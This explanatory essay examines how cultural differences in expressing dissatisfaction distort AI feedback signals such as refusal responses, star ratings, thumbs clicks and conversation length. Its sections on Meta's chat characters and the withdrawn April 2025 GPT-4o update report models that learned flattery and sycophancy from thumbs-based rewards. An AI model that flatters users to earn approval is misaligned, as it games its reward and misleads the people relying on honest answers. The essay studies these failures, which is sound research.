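Each human group had only 11 people, but the gap between native speakers and non-Iranians is large. The models tested date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Those tested did much better when the scenarios were in Persian. GPT-4o, for example, improved by 33 percentage points, so it had evidently learned some of the conventions but seldom applied them in English.

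General politeness was a poor guide to whether a reply was appropriate. An automatic classifier rated 84.5% of one model's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met Persian expectations. This matters when developers use language models to infer satisfaction from users' messages. If an Iranian user answers an offer of further help with "No, I couldn't trouble you", a model may record a rejection even though the user is waiting for the assistant to offer again.

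This could easily happen after an AI refuses a request, because 55% of the refusals Li and colleagues studied offered to help with something else. A ritual no to such an offer would look like a lack of interest. Taarof might also lead users to insist after the assistant says no, but this inference is weaker because the ritual mostly concerns offers, gifts and payments between people. Gohari Sadr and colleagues didn't study users whose requests an AI had refused.

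### Complaining or leaving quietly

Research on customers offers a closer parallel to the choice between arguing with an assistant and closing the window. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished complaining to an organization (*voice*) from leaving it (*exit*). In 2001, Raymond Liu and Peter McClure found that dissatisfied South Korean consumers were less likely than Americans to complain to the seller and more likely to respond privately, for instance by telling friends or buying elsewhere.

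If the same pattern held for assistants, it would distort a measure of how many users accept refusals. Suppose an assistant refuses 100 users in each of two countries, and 60 in each country privately object.

| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| Privately object | 60 | 60 |
| Object and say so | 30 | 6 |
| Object and say nothing | 30 | 54 |
| Accept the refusal | 40 | 40 |
| Acceptance if silence counts as agreement | 70% | 94% |

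The developer would conclude that the refusals were nearly perfect in the second country, even though users in both countries accepted them at the same rate. If the 54 users who objected silently then moved to a competitor, a drop in usage might be the only sign that they were dissatisfied.

Whether the pattern carries over depends on why people stay silent. Someone who keeps quiet to avoid embarrassing a shop assistant may complain more freely to a chatbot. Someone who thinks complaints achieve nothing may expect even less from complaining to a machine. Trying another chatbot is also easier than changing banks, which could encourage people everywhere to leave without complaining.

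### Whether people treat software as a social partner

Research on refusals between people applies to AI only if users bring some of their social habits to the conversation, and the extent to which they do may vary by country. For *Coimagining the Future of Voice Assistants with Cultural Sensitivity* (2024), people in Japan and the United States wrote imaginary conversations with a voice assistant. Both groups included small talk, humor and disagreement, but Americans more often wrote about personal topics and built a relationship with the assistant. Imagined conversations are weak evidence about real ones, but these suggest that Americans might sometimes be the more sociable users.

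In *AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans* (2025), participants talked to a chatbot and could tag its messages with labels such as "disrespectful". A version designed for open-minded discussion increased empathy toward another culture among American participants but not among Latin American ones. The paper suggests that the chatbot's manner may have suited Americans better. Since the chatbot wasn't refusing requests, the result doesn't show how either group would react to a refusal.

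### An experiment that would compare cultures

No published study appears to compare how people in different cultures respond to refusals by an AI, at least in the computer-science literature. An experiment could give people in several countries real tasks, such as planning a trip or drafting a complaint to a landlord, and pay them for good results. The assistant would refuse some harmless requests at random. The requests would be the same in every country, as would the three kinds of refusal: one blunt, one with a reason, and one with an apology and an alternative. Randomly assigning bilingual participants a language would help separate the effect of language from that of culture.

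Participants should be free to argue, rephrase, change the subject or leave. The study's browser would include a search engine and a second chatbot, so researchers could see who left for another tool and who gave up on the task.

The hardest part would be finding out what people wanted without relying on how politely they treated the assistant. After each task, participants could privately choose which assistant to use for the next one, knowing that their pay depended on the result. Researchers could then compare people from different countries who made the same choice. If Koreans and Americans who switched assistants had complained equally often beforehand, that would be evidence of measurement invariance. If the Americans had complained much more, that would point to an expression difference. Researchers would also need to check the choice measure, since loyalty to a familiar tool may vary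 between countries too.

To test whether social habits explain the result, the researchers could tell some participants, who had already consented to possible deception, that a human assistant was writing the responses. If countries differed when participants thought the assistant was human but not when they thought it was software, that would suggest that research on human refusals doesn't apply to refusals by software.

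Such a study would need about 200 dissatisfied people per country to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between complaint rates of 20% and 10%. If half the participants minded being refused, it would need about 400 refused participants per country, and more to compare the different wordings.

Kireyev's method is an easier first step because it can be adapted to other languages. Researchers could compare users in different countries who sent nearly identical requests to the same model, and count how many retried, complained or went silent after a refusal. This would show whether reactions differ between countries, but not whether the silent users were content.

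## Star ratings and thumbs that users give unprompted

Researchers ask survey respondents and paid raters to answer every question, but people who use a film site or a chatbot can ignore the rating buttons, and most do. Voluntary ratings therefore depend on both what people think and whether they bother to say so. *Selective reporting* is the bias that arises when people with one opinion are more likely to leave a rating than people with another. Culture could affect people's opinions, how they turn an opinion into stars, or whether they rate at all.

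### How posting habits distort ratings

Suppose viewers in two countries have the same opinions of a film and would give it the same ratings if somebody asked them all. In country A, 20% of viewers who would give one or five stars post a rating, compared with 5% of those who would give two or four and 2% of those who would give three. In country B, the posting rate is 4% for one to three stars, 8% for four and 12% for five.

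| Stars | All viewers, in both countries | Posted in country A | Posted in country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 29% | 7% |
| 2 | 20% | 15% | 14% |
| 3 | 40% | 12% | 29% |
| 4 | 20% | 15% | 29% |
| 5 | 10% | 29% | 21% |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

The film seems to divide people in country A and to please them in country B. In general, if $P_g(x)$ is the share of people in group $g$ who would give rating $x$, and $s_g(x)$ is the chance that such a person posts it, the posted ratings follow

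$$P_g(x \mid \text{posted}) = \frac{P_g(x)\,s_g(x)}{\sum_{x'} P_g(x')\,s_g(x')}$$

Posted ratings alone can't separate $P_g$ from $s_g$. An analyst also needs benchmark ratings of the same films from people who didn't choose whether to rate them. Dividing each score's share of the posted ratings by its share of the benchmark ratings shows which opinions are over-represented. Response styles should mostly cancel, because people who avoid the ends of a scale should do so in both sets of ratings.

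### The same films on IMDb and Douban

Koh, Hu and Clemons (2010), in *Do online reviews reflect a product's true perceived quality?*, tried to make this comparison for China and the United States. Between December 2008 and January 2009, they collected ratings from US users of IMDb and from Douban, a similar Chinese site. IMDb users rate films from 1 to 10, and Douban users give one to five stars.

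They took 1,000 random films from each site and looked at those with a middling average, 5 on IMDb and 3 on Douban. The IMDb ratings had a W shape, with peaks at both ends and in the middle, while the Douban ratings formed a bell curve.

The random samples contained different films, so Koh and colleagues also took IMDb's 100 highest-ranked and 100 lowest-ranked films and looked up the same titles on Douban. For the highest-ranked films, the two sites differed modestly, with fewer top and bottom scores on Douban. For the lowest-ranked films, the most common rating on IMDb was 1, while the Douban ratings still formed a bell curve. The pattern was similar when they started from Douban's highest-ranked and lowest-ranked films.

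These results fitted Koh and colleagues' expectation that collectivist raters would care more about harmony and stay closer to the consensus. The psychologist Geert Hofstede had classified the United States as highly individualist and China as collectivist. Koh and colleagues estimated how strongly each new rating followed the average of earlier ones, and concluded that Chinese raters stayed within the range set by the crowd while Americans went beyond it when they disliked a film. The evidence about the Americans is weak. The text gives the key coefficient a p-value below 0.001, but the results table marks it as significant only at the 10% level.

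### Whether posted ratings match general opinion

The difference in shape could mean that Americans hold stronger opinions about films, or that Americans with moderate opinions don't post. To find out, Koh and colleagues needed a benchmark for each country.

For China, researchers emailed 1,500 university students a survey asking them to rate whichever of 16 films they had seen. Replies came from 87 Chinese students and 212 Singaporeans. The Chinese students' ratings formed a bell curve, much like the ratings on Douban, and the two averages didn't differ significantly ($p = 0.66$). The Singaporeans' ratings looked similar.

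A survey of Americans drew too few replies, so the researchers used about a million ratings from MovieLens, a site that recommends films. MovieLens users had to rate at least 35 films and got better recommendations if they rated more, which gave them a reason to rate films they found mediocre. Among the 685 films with an average of 3, the ratings had a single peak. IMDb ratings of middling films still had a W shape after the researchers converted them to a five-point scale.

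Koh and colleagues concluded that Douban's ratings represented the silent majority of viewers fairly well, while IMDb's over-represented Americans with extreme opinions. If that is right, plentiful, extreme ratings can be a worse guide to general opinion than moderate ones.

### Other explanations for the difference

The rating scales are the least worrying difference between the two sites. One star out of five covers a wider range of opinion than 1 out of 10, so Douban's five-star scale should have had more ratings at its ends, but it had fewer.

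Differences between the audiences are a bigger problem. IMDb's 100 worst films had 191,411 ratings from Americans on IMDb but only 4,151 ratings on Douban. The best films had more ratings than the worst on both sites, by a factor of about 15 on IMDb and about 117 on Douban. Koh and colleagues took this as a sign that Chinese viewers were reluctant to criticize, but acknowledged that few people in China may have watched the worst American films. Those who did may have been unusually fond of the genre or the actors.

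Each country also had only one site, so differences between the countries can't be separated from differences between the sites. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of online movie word-of-mouth on consumer choice*, found the same pattern in ratings from 2010 to 2015, with more extreme reviews from Americans and more moderate ones from Chinese users. The pattern therefore lasted, but this study also compared IMDb with Douban. It also found that one-star reviews reduced a film's box office in China but not in the United States. Chinese viewers may have to dislike a film more before they give it one star, or Chinese audiences may simply pay more attention to reviews.

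The weakest part of the argument is the use of a different benchmark for each country. The Chinese benchmark came from 87 students, probably living in Singapore, where two of the researchers worked. The American benchmark came from MovieLens, whose users wanted film recommendations, and Koh and colleagues describe no step to exclude users from other countries. The gap between IMDb and MovieLens could therefore reflect two kinds of film fan rather than selective reporting. The match between Douban and the students is also limited evidence, because a sample of 87 could easily miss a moderate difference.

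Some of the survey answers suggest selective reporting in Asia. Only 14% of the Singaporeans had ever posted a film rating. 67% said they would be most likely to post one when they liked a film very much, and 29% said when a film had badly disappointed them. If they behaved as they said, their posted ratings would be too favorable, as in country B. A bell-shaped distribution doesn't rule this out, because country B's ratings also have few one-star scores and a peak in the middle of the scale.

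A better test would use the same benchmark in both countries. Researchers could ask random samples of Chinese and American viewers to rate the same films, then check which of them had also posted ratings.

### Restaurant reviews in Japan, China and the United States

Voluntary ratings from China aren't always moderate. Wan and Nakayama, in *A Sentiment Analysis of Star-rating* (2022), compared reviews of Japanese restaurants on Yelp in the United States, on Yelp in Japan and on Dianping, a Chinese review site. Each set contained 55,000 to 89,000 reviews.

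| Stars | United States | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 31% | 54% |
| 4 | 29% | 44% | 27% |
| 3 | 13% | 21% | 11% |
| 2 | 9% | 3% | 3% |
| 1 | 9% | 1% | 5% |

Chinese reviewers used the ends of the scale most often, in 59% of reviews, compared with 50% in the United States and 32% in Japan. Nearly all of the extreme Chinese ratings were favorable, and one-star reviews were rarer in China than in the United States, so these data fit a reluctance to criticize better than a general preference for the middle of the scale. They also show that a country's rating habits on a film site may not carry over to a restaurant site. Dianping's form may also have influenced the ratings, because it asks for four separate scores as well as an overall rating.

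Wan and Nakayama then used IBM software to measure how strongly each star rating was associated with positive and negative expressions in the review text. In the United States and China, five-star reviews were most strongly associated with praise. In Japan, four-star reviews were, scoring 233 on the software's index compared with 178 for five-star reviews. Wan and Nakayama suggest that many Japanese customers reserve five stars for perfection, which they connect to *kaizen*, the pursuit of continual improvement. They note that most restaurants on Tabelog, a Japanese review site, score around 3.5 out of 5.

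The mismatch is less clear once criticism is included. Japanese four-star reviews were also more strongly associated with negative expressions than five-star reviews were, with scores of 99 and 58. The ratio of praise to criticism was 2.4 for four stars and 3.1 for five. Four-star reviewers may have mentioned more things they liked and more things they didn't. But if a Japanese four-star review expresses as much enthusiasm as an American five-star one, a company that compared the countries' averages would underestimate how much Japanese customers enjoyed their meals.

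The text gives analysts a second measure of each reviewer's opinion, which can help reveal differences in how people use stars. It can't correct for selective reporting, because customers who didn't post a rating didn't write a review either. The reviewers had also eaten at different restaurants, so the lack of one-star ratings in Japan might just mean Japanese restaurants are better in Tokyo and Osaka than in Las Vegas.

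### How few AI answers get a rating

Ratings of AI products are even sparser. When Nam and colleagues studied Google's coding assistant in 2025, developers had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. These ratings came from about 2% of conversations. Nam and colleagues attribute the low rate to a lack of motivation, since developers have to interrupt their work to click.

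How often users give feedback depends heavily on the product. Users of Meta's research chatbot BlenderBot 3 gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on nearly 7% of turns, according to early figures in *BlenderBot 3* (2022). *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes a larger set of conversations, in which 31% of users clicked a thumb at least once, but fewer than 5% of the chatbot's messages got one. People trying out a public experiment may have been more willing to give feedback than programmers at work.

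When users give a thumb, it carries some information. In the Google data, 32 turns had both a thumb and a clearly positive or negative follow-up message, and the two tended to match. Crowd workers who reviewed BlenderBot conversations agreed with 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes.

Users gave no thumb on the other 99.4% of turns, so without assumptions about who clicks, the Google data are compatible with almost any level of satisfaction. There are also too few thumbs to say much about differences between countries. If the 200 thumbs came equally from ten countries, each country would supply 20, and the margin of error on its share of positive thumbs could be about 22 percentage points in either direction.

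Companies with hundreds of millions of users can collect enough ratings to eliminate this sampling error, but not the bias from selective reporting. Suppose 70% of answers satisfy users in each of two equally large countries. In the first, users rate 1% of answers whether or not they are satisfied, so 70% of ratings are thumbs-up. In the second, users rate 1% of the answers they like but only 0.25% of those they dislike, so about 90% are thumbs-up. More ratings would not close this gap. The first country would also supply 80% of all thumbs-down ratings, so a model trained on them would learn mostly what users there dislike.

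Training can also treat silence as disapproval. For their model of heart reactions, Han and colleagues labeled every message that got a heart as 1 and every other message as 0. A user who never leaves hearts therefore contributes only negative examples, however much they like the answers.

### What makes people click

Even when people click, a thumb may have little to do with the quality of the answer. Nie and colleagues describe several patterns in user feedback on Meta's chat characters that made thumbs unsuitable as a direct reward.

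Users often gave no thumbs-up when a character asked a clarifying question, then gave one to the concrete answer that followed. A model trained on these ratings learned to prefer long answers over clarifying questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when characters were thanking them or wishing them good night, so the model learned to favor flattery. Similarly, Han and colleagues found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get a heart, and that assistants trained to earn hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions.

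These habits could easily vary between cultures. If people in one country usually end conversations with a friendly gesture, they might give more thumbs-up and hearts than equally satisfied people elsewhere, mostly on goodbye messages. Neither Meta team reports testing this.

The share of thumbs that were positive also varied by activity, for example between romantic role-play and image generation. Countries can therefore have different shares of positive thumbs just because people use a product for different things. Suppose 90% of thumbs on role-play and 60% of thumbs on images are positive. In a country where 80% of thumbs are on role-play and the rest are on images, 84% of all thumbs would be positive. In a country where only 20% are on role-play, 66% would be positive, even if people in both countries had the same tastes and rating habits.

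### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-documented case of thumbs ratings contributing to a bad product is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model too flattering. The update's training included a reward based on users' thumbs clicks. OpenAI released the update over April 24 and 25, and by April 27 it could see that the model was too eager to please. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

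The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI suspects the combination was responsible. The thumbs reward may therefore have contributed, but it hasn't been shown to be the only cause.

Before the release, some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and its other evaluations looked good. Live tests with users were also favorable, but they were not an independent check on the reward, because such tests measure thumbs as well as side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-up would be expected to do well on that measure whether or not it had become more useful. OpenAI released the model based on the live tests and later called that the wrong decision.

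OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, went further, arguing that "including thumbs up data at all is risky" because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

OpenAI also noted that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users "across every culture and context", and that one default personality couldn't suit them all. It didn't say in either of its accounts whether the clicks came disproportionately from some countries, or whether users in some countries disliked the flattery more.

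### Whether thumbs use differs between countries

No company appears to have published how often people in different countries or language groups click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on AI answers, though the data probably exist. OpenAI publishes regular statistics on where people use ChatGPT and what they discuss, based on messages sent between July 2024 and September 2026. Meta's team tracked the region and language of the conversations it used for training. Either company could presumably break down thumbs the same way.

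Surveys haven't shown how often people in different regions give this feedback. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed about 520 people on ChatGPT's feedback features and recorded where they lived. About 55% lived in Europe outside the United Kingdom and 16% in Africa, but those figures only describe who took the survey.

When a game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, has enough user reviews in a language, Steam now calculates a score from those reviews and shows it to people who use that language. GamingOnLinux's *Valve announce language-specific user review scores for Steam games* (2025) reports that Valve, which owns Steam, made the change because a game may have a bad translation or contain references that only some players understand. PC Gamer's *Steam launches 'language-specific' review scores* reports that Valve expects some languages to have more positive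 scores than others for the same game.

Separate scores for each language make it easier to compare two games, because speakers of one language probably review both games with similar habits. An AI developer could likewise compare two versions of an assistant among speakers of the same language. But if a game scores 60% in Korean and 85% in English, Valve can't tell from the scores whether the Korean translation is poor, Korean players want something different, or satisfied Korean players are less likely to leave a review.

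## Engagement and conversation length

Most people never click a rating button, but everyone who uses a service leaves a record of how often they return and how long they stay. Engagement data therefore avoid much of the selective reporting that distorts star and thumb ratings, but they are harder to interpret. Someone who sends an assistant 20 messages may be enjoying the conversation, working through a large project or repeatedly failing to get a correct answer. A user may also leave after one message because they got what they needed or because they decided the assistant was useless.

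This ambiguity exists even within one company. In the Google study, conversations with negative sentiment were the longest, and about a third of all conversations contained a single request, with no follow-up to show whether the response helped. Nam and colleagues also checked whether developers who sounded happier over four weeks were more likely to use the assistant in the next four. The correlation was only 0.15, so sentiment accounted for about 2% of the variation in later use. The correlation may be low partly because the automatic sentiment labels matched human judgments only 75% of the time. People also return to tools they dislike if their job requires it, and stop using good ones when a project ends.

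### Treating engagement as a measurement of value

Social media companies faced this problem before chatbots became popular. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) argued in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that a platform should estimate the probability that a user valued an item, given everything the user did with it, instead of just adding up clicks, replies and shares with weights that engineers pick by hand.

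Their anchor is a single behavior whose relation to value the analyst already knows. For notifications on Twitter, they chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value. In a simplified version of the model, users press the button on a fixed fraction $q$ of the notifications they don't value, whatever else they do with them. Then

$$P(V=0 \mid b) = \frac{P(A=1 \mid b)}{q}$$

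where $V=0$ means that the user didn't value the notification, $A=1$ means that they pressed the button, and $b$ is some other behavior, such as a reply. Suppose $q$ is 4%. If users press the button on 0.4% of the notifications they reply to, 10% of those notifications were unwanted. If they press it on 1.6% of the notifications they click, 40% of those were unwanted. A reply is then better evidence of value than a click.

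The full model also accounts for people opening a notification before deciding to reject it. When Milli and colleagues left this out, clicking seemed to signal dislike, lowering the probability of value from an initial 50% to 32%. With it included, a click raised the probability to 65%, a reply to 93%, and lingering on the tweet for more than 12 seconds to 95%. A long session in the app raised it to 91% if the notification had brought the user there, but only to 64% if the user was already in the app.

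These figures depend on bold assumptions. To estimate how people treat notifications they value, the researchers compared notifications that Twitter sent at random with ones its algorithm chose, assuming that none of the random ones had value and half of the chosen ones did. If the algorithm had learned to attract clicks, clicks would look like evidence of value for that reason alone, as the researchers acknowledge. They checked whether the results were plausible but left comparisons with users' survey answers to future work.

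The method could also mislead a developer who compared countries. Suppose users in a second country value the same notifications but press the button on only 2% of those they don't want. They would then press it on 0.8% of the notifications they clicked, and a developer who assumed that $q$ was 4% would conclude that 20% were unwanted, when the true figure was 40%. A press would still show that a notification was unwanted, but the lack of one would be weaker evidence in the second country that the notification was wanted.

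Fitting a separate model for each country would solve only part of the problem. Milli and colleagues, who used a single model for all users, had to assume what share of notifications users valued overall, and they chose one half. Using one half for every country would show which behaviors best indicated value in each, but it would require assuming that average satisfaction was the same everywhere.

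Rewarding engagement can also change what people produce. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models creators who can attract users through effort or tricks. In one of its examples, engagement is the sum of the two. If the platform could reward only effort, creators would stop using tricks. An assistant trained to keep people talking could likewise learn to be useful or to end every answer with a teasing question. Companies still rely on engagement, as Meta did for its chat characters.

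### What long conversations contain

Chat logs include users' own words, which can help explain why a conversation continued. Liu and colleagues read 108 conversations from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, the second of which comes from a site where people compare chatbots. They marked every user message that gave feedback on an earlier answer. From the fifth user message onward, 85 of 86 messages in WildChat gave such feedback, as did 24 of 25 in LMSYS. Much of it was negative, and praise was rare.

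Liu and colleagues defined negative feedback broadly, so their finding doesn't necessarily mean that long conversations are mostly failures. They counted asking the assistant to label an axis on a chart it had just drawn as negative feedback, because the first answer didn't fully meet the request. Peng and colleagues, who used different categories, classed most WildChat follow-ups as neutral. Some people state a request in full at the start, while others add details as they go. If that habit varies between cultures, Liu and colleagues' definition would make the people who add details seem harder to please.

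Liu and colleagues also tested whether the feedback was useful for training. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, write new answers to requests whose original answers had drawn negative feedback, either with or without seeing that feedback. They then trained smaller models on the new answers. The table shows the results for one model, Vicuna-7B, using conversations from WildChat. MT-Bench consists of 80 short two-part questions, while WildBench contains longer and more detailed requests from real users.

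| Training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Encourage praised answers, discourage criticized ones | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to requests that drew negative feedback | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New answers written with the feedback in view | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the content of the feedback gave the best score on the short questions and the worst on the detailed ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on feedback teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes, which makes its answers worse when a request already says exactly what the user wants. Label quality may also have limited the results. On the conversations the researchers had read themselves, their automatic labeler found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

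### Whether dissatisfaction shows in the text

Liu and colleagues decided for themselves which messages were negative. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya et al., 2026) instead used 107 English ChatGPT conversations in which the users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. The researchers tested whether models could identify the user messages that came right after such an answer, which made up 17.8% of the 824 user messages.

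They scored each model by *average precision*. The model ranks messages by how likely they are to come from a dissatisfied user, and the score is roughly the share of flagged messages that actually do, averaged over stricter and looser cutoffs for flagging. Random guessing would score 17.8%. The best methods scored about 33%, so on average about two thirds of the messages they flagged were false alarms. GPT-5.1 scored 26% without training on the data.

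A small language model trained for the task scored 33% when it saw only the user's reply and 32% when it saw only the assistant's answer, so its success doesn't show that users reveal much in their replies. GPT-5.1 did better with the reply (26%) than with the answer (20%). The trained models' scores may be slightly too high, because messages from the same conversation could appear in both the training and the test data.

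The dissatisfied messages were often brief. One user responded to a draft with "SHORTER". Another, after asking for "10 more" uses for a brick, asked for "5 more", which could just as easily be a sign of interest. A method that looked for unusual messages worked much better in English when it could compare a message with the same user's previous one. Saito and colleagues then tried that method in three other languages.

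| Language | Conversations | Random guessing | Current message only | With previous message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 107 | 17.8% | 20.0% | 32.8% |
| Polish | 20 | 13.2% | 15.9% | 16.7% |
| Spanish | 6 | 20.7% | 25.6% | 30.6% |
| Japanese | 26 | 26.1% | 31.7% | 30.7% |

The previous message helped a great deal in English but barely helped in Polish or Japanese. People may show dissatisfaction differently in these languages, but the tests also differed in other ways. The method learned from other English conversations before the English test, but the other languages had too little data for this. Polish users often left out accents, which may have confused the software. The researchers gathered the Japanese conversations from paid crowd workers but took those in the other three languages from an older data set, so the Japanese users may have been talking to a newer version of ChatGPT.

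In one Japanese conversation, the user told ChatGPT "No" and corrected it about which broadcast they meant, but didn't mark the answer as dissatisfying. Saito and colleagues suggest that Japanese speakers may express dissatisfaction less explicitly. This example is weak support for that idea, because the user corrected the assistant openly. The mistake may not have bothered them, or they may have been reluctant to label the answer as bad. If that reluctance is more common in some cultures, self-reports too would understate dissatisfaction there.

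### What companies publish about use by country

Anthropic and OpenAI have published country-level data on how people use their assistants, but the data cover purposes in more detail than conversation length. In the September 2025 edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic's series of reports on the use of Claude, requests to debug web applications were 2.1 times as common in India as worldwide. Legal requests were five times as common in Brazil as worldwide, and requests about cooking and meal planning were 1.4 times as common in the United States. In the January 2026 edition, which examined a million conversations from one week in November, Anthropic (2026) found that coursework made up a larger share of use in poorer countries, and personal use a larger share in richer ones.

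People's use of ChatGPT also varies by country. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), 7.8% of messages worldwide involved making, analyzing or finding images and other media, compared with more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. People were more than twice as likely to ask ChatGPT to produce something or carry out a task at work as outside it.

Anthropic also distinguishes between handing Claude a task and working on it together. People in countries with lower use per person, which tend to be poorer, delegate more. In its June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) notes that its earlier research found more delegation in lower-income economies even after adjusting for task mix. Cultural attitudes to authority or expertise might explain this, but so might income. The pattern wasn't statistically significant among US states, but this is only weak evidence against a general effect of income,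 because there are only 50 states and their incomes differ less than those of countries.

Delegation also changes too quickly for culture to be the main influence. The share of Claude conversations in which users handed over a task with little back-and-forth rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. Anthropic suggests that better models and users' growing familiarity with them may have caused the rise, and that new features such as memory and file creation may have caused the fall. A researcher who compared one country's August data with another's November data could mistake a product change for a cultural difference.

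### How task mix alone changes average length

Average conversation length depends on what people use an assistant for. If $w_{gk}$ is the share of conversations in country $g$ devoted to task $k$, and $L_{gk}$ is the average length of those conversations, then the country's overall average is

$$\bar L_g = \sum_k w_{gk} L_{gk}$$

Suppose that in both country A and country B, debugging takes ten messages on average and getting an explanation takes three. Debugging makes up 60% of conversations in country A and 20% in country B.

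| | Country A | Country B | Country B, one extra message per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | 10 messages | 10 messages | 11 messages |
| Explanation | 3 messages | 3 messages | 4 messages |
| Share of debugging | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Overall average | 7.2 messages | 4.4 messages | 5.4 messages |

The average in country A is 64% higher than in country B, although people in both countries behave identically once they start a task. In the last column, people in country B send more messages than people in country A in both kinds of conversation, but their overall average is lower, so a developer who looked only at the overall averages would get the direction of the difference wrong.

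A comparison should therefore use the same mix of tasks for both countries. If half the tasks were debugging and half were explanations, the average conversation would be 6.5 messages long in country A and 7.5 in the last column. The task categories also need to be narrow, because debugging a small script and debugging a banking system may have little in common.

Conversation length depends on the product as well as the task. In the June 2026 data, writing a blog post or article with Claude in its chat or Cowork products typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, which is designed to work more independently, a session that produced a blog post typically contained one human prompt. If people in one country switched to agents earlier, their conversations would become shorter even if they liked the assistant more.

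Adjusting for task mix can remove some real cultural differences. For example, people in some countries may be more willing to discuss a divorce with a chatbot, and that willingness may be cultural. An adjusted comparison shows whether people behave differently during the same task, but not why they chose it.

### Other explanations to rule out

Message counts can differ between countries because users in one have more experience with the product. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first. It also reports that user numbers grew fastest, in relative terms, in Africa and Asia, where a larger share of users may therefore be new. Suppose that 80% of users in one country and 20% in another have reached the six-month level, while the rest send the starting number of messages. The first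 country's users will send about 27% more messages on average, even if use grows with experience in the same way in both countries.

How people work with an assistant also varies with experience. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier refined their work with Claude more often and delegated less. Their conversations were also about four percentage points more likely to succeed, after controls for task, model, language and country. They may have learned to use Claude better, or people who had poor results may have stopped using it. In either case, a country with many recent users could show more delegation for reasons unrelated to its culture.

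Models process text as tokens, and the same sentence often takes more tokens in other languages than in English, particularly in languages with little training data. If a Burmese message took twice as many tokens as its English translation, Burmese speakers would seem to write twice as much as English speakers saying the same thing. Counting words is also unreliable, since Japanese doesn't normally put spaces between words and Finnish can express in one word what takes several in English. Counting messages avoids these problems, but some people send one long message where others send three short ones.

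If an assistant makes more mistakes in one language, conversations in that language can be longer or shorter as a result. Suppose each answer has an 80% chance of being right in one language and a 50% chance in another. If people keep asking until they get a right answer, they need an average of 1.25 attempts in the first language and 2 in the second. If everyone gives up after one failure, every conversation has one attempt in both languages, so conversation length doesn't reflect the difference in quality.

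People who type on phones may write shorter messages than people with physical keyboards, and an unreliable connection can end a conversation early. Expensive mobile data probably affects the use of images and voice more than text, which uses very little data. Anthropic suggests that continuous internet access may be one reason for the larger share of personal use in rich countries.

Free plans usually limit use, so a conversation may end because the user has reached the limit. Anthropic notes that coursework may be better suited to free use than complex professional work such as software engineering. A subscription that costs the same everywhere takes a larger share of income in poorer countries, so price could affect both conversation length and the choice of tasks. OpenAI reports the share of ChatGPT messages about work separately for each plan, which could help researchers check this.

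A difference in delegation between two countries could come partly from the gender mix of their users. Among about 9,700 Claude users who took an Anthropic survey, women delegated in a smaller share of their sessions than men did, by 7.3 percentage points after adjusting for occupation, although women made up only 12% of the sample. OpenAI's estimates, which infer gender from names, suggest that women send more ChatGPT messages than men in Brazil and Poland, while men send more in Pakistan and Bangladesh.

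Coursework fell from 19% of Claude conversations in November 2025 to 12% in February 2026, and Anthropic attributes part of the drop to winter breaks. Countries with different school calendars could therefore have different shares of coursework in a given week but similar shares over a whole year.

### Which cultural claims remain untested

These studies and usage reports don't compare engagement among equally satisfied people in different countries, so they leave several plausible claims about culture untested.

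Politeness can make conversations longer. Nam and colleagues draw on a theory from the 1990s that people apply social rules to computers without noticing. If people in one country usually end with a message saying thank you and goodbye, a conversation of four messages grows to five, a 25% increase that doesn't reflect more interest. A developer who treats a quick follow-up as a good sign, as Meta's team did, would count polite thanks for a bad answer as a success. Directness could shorten conversations if blunt users corrected an assistant once while others hinted at the problem over several messages.

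Another claim is that people who are used to deferring to authority delegate more to AI. The country data on Claude fit this claim, but they could also reflect differences in income, experience or the products people use. Surveying Claude users about their attitudes to authority and linking their answers to their conversations would give better evidence than national averages.

It is also unclear whether returning to a service or lingering on a recommendation is equally good evidence in every country that people value it. Milli and colleagues' model could estimate this for each country only if researchers knew how readily people there press buttons such as "See less often".

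A developer could start by asking a random sample of users, right after a conversation, whether they got what they needed. It could then check whether conversation length still differed between countries among people who gave the same answer, did the same task and had similar experience. But many users would ignore the question, and those who answered might do so out of courtesy.

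## Methods for separating expression from preference

Asking users whether they got what they needed helps only if their answers mean the same thing in every country. Researchers have several ways to check whether they do or to correct for differences. Each method needs its own assumption, because behavior alone can't separate what people want from how they show it.

### Anchoring vignettes

An *anchoring vignette* is a short description of a fictional person, whom respondents rate on the same scale they use for themselves. Since everyone reads the same description, differences in their ratings should reflect differences in how they use the scale.

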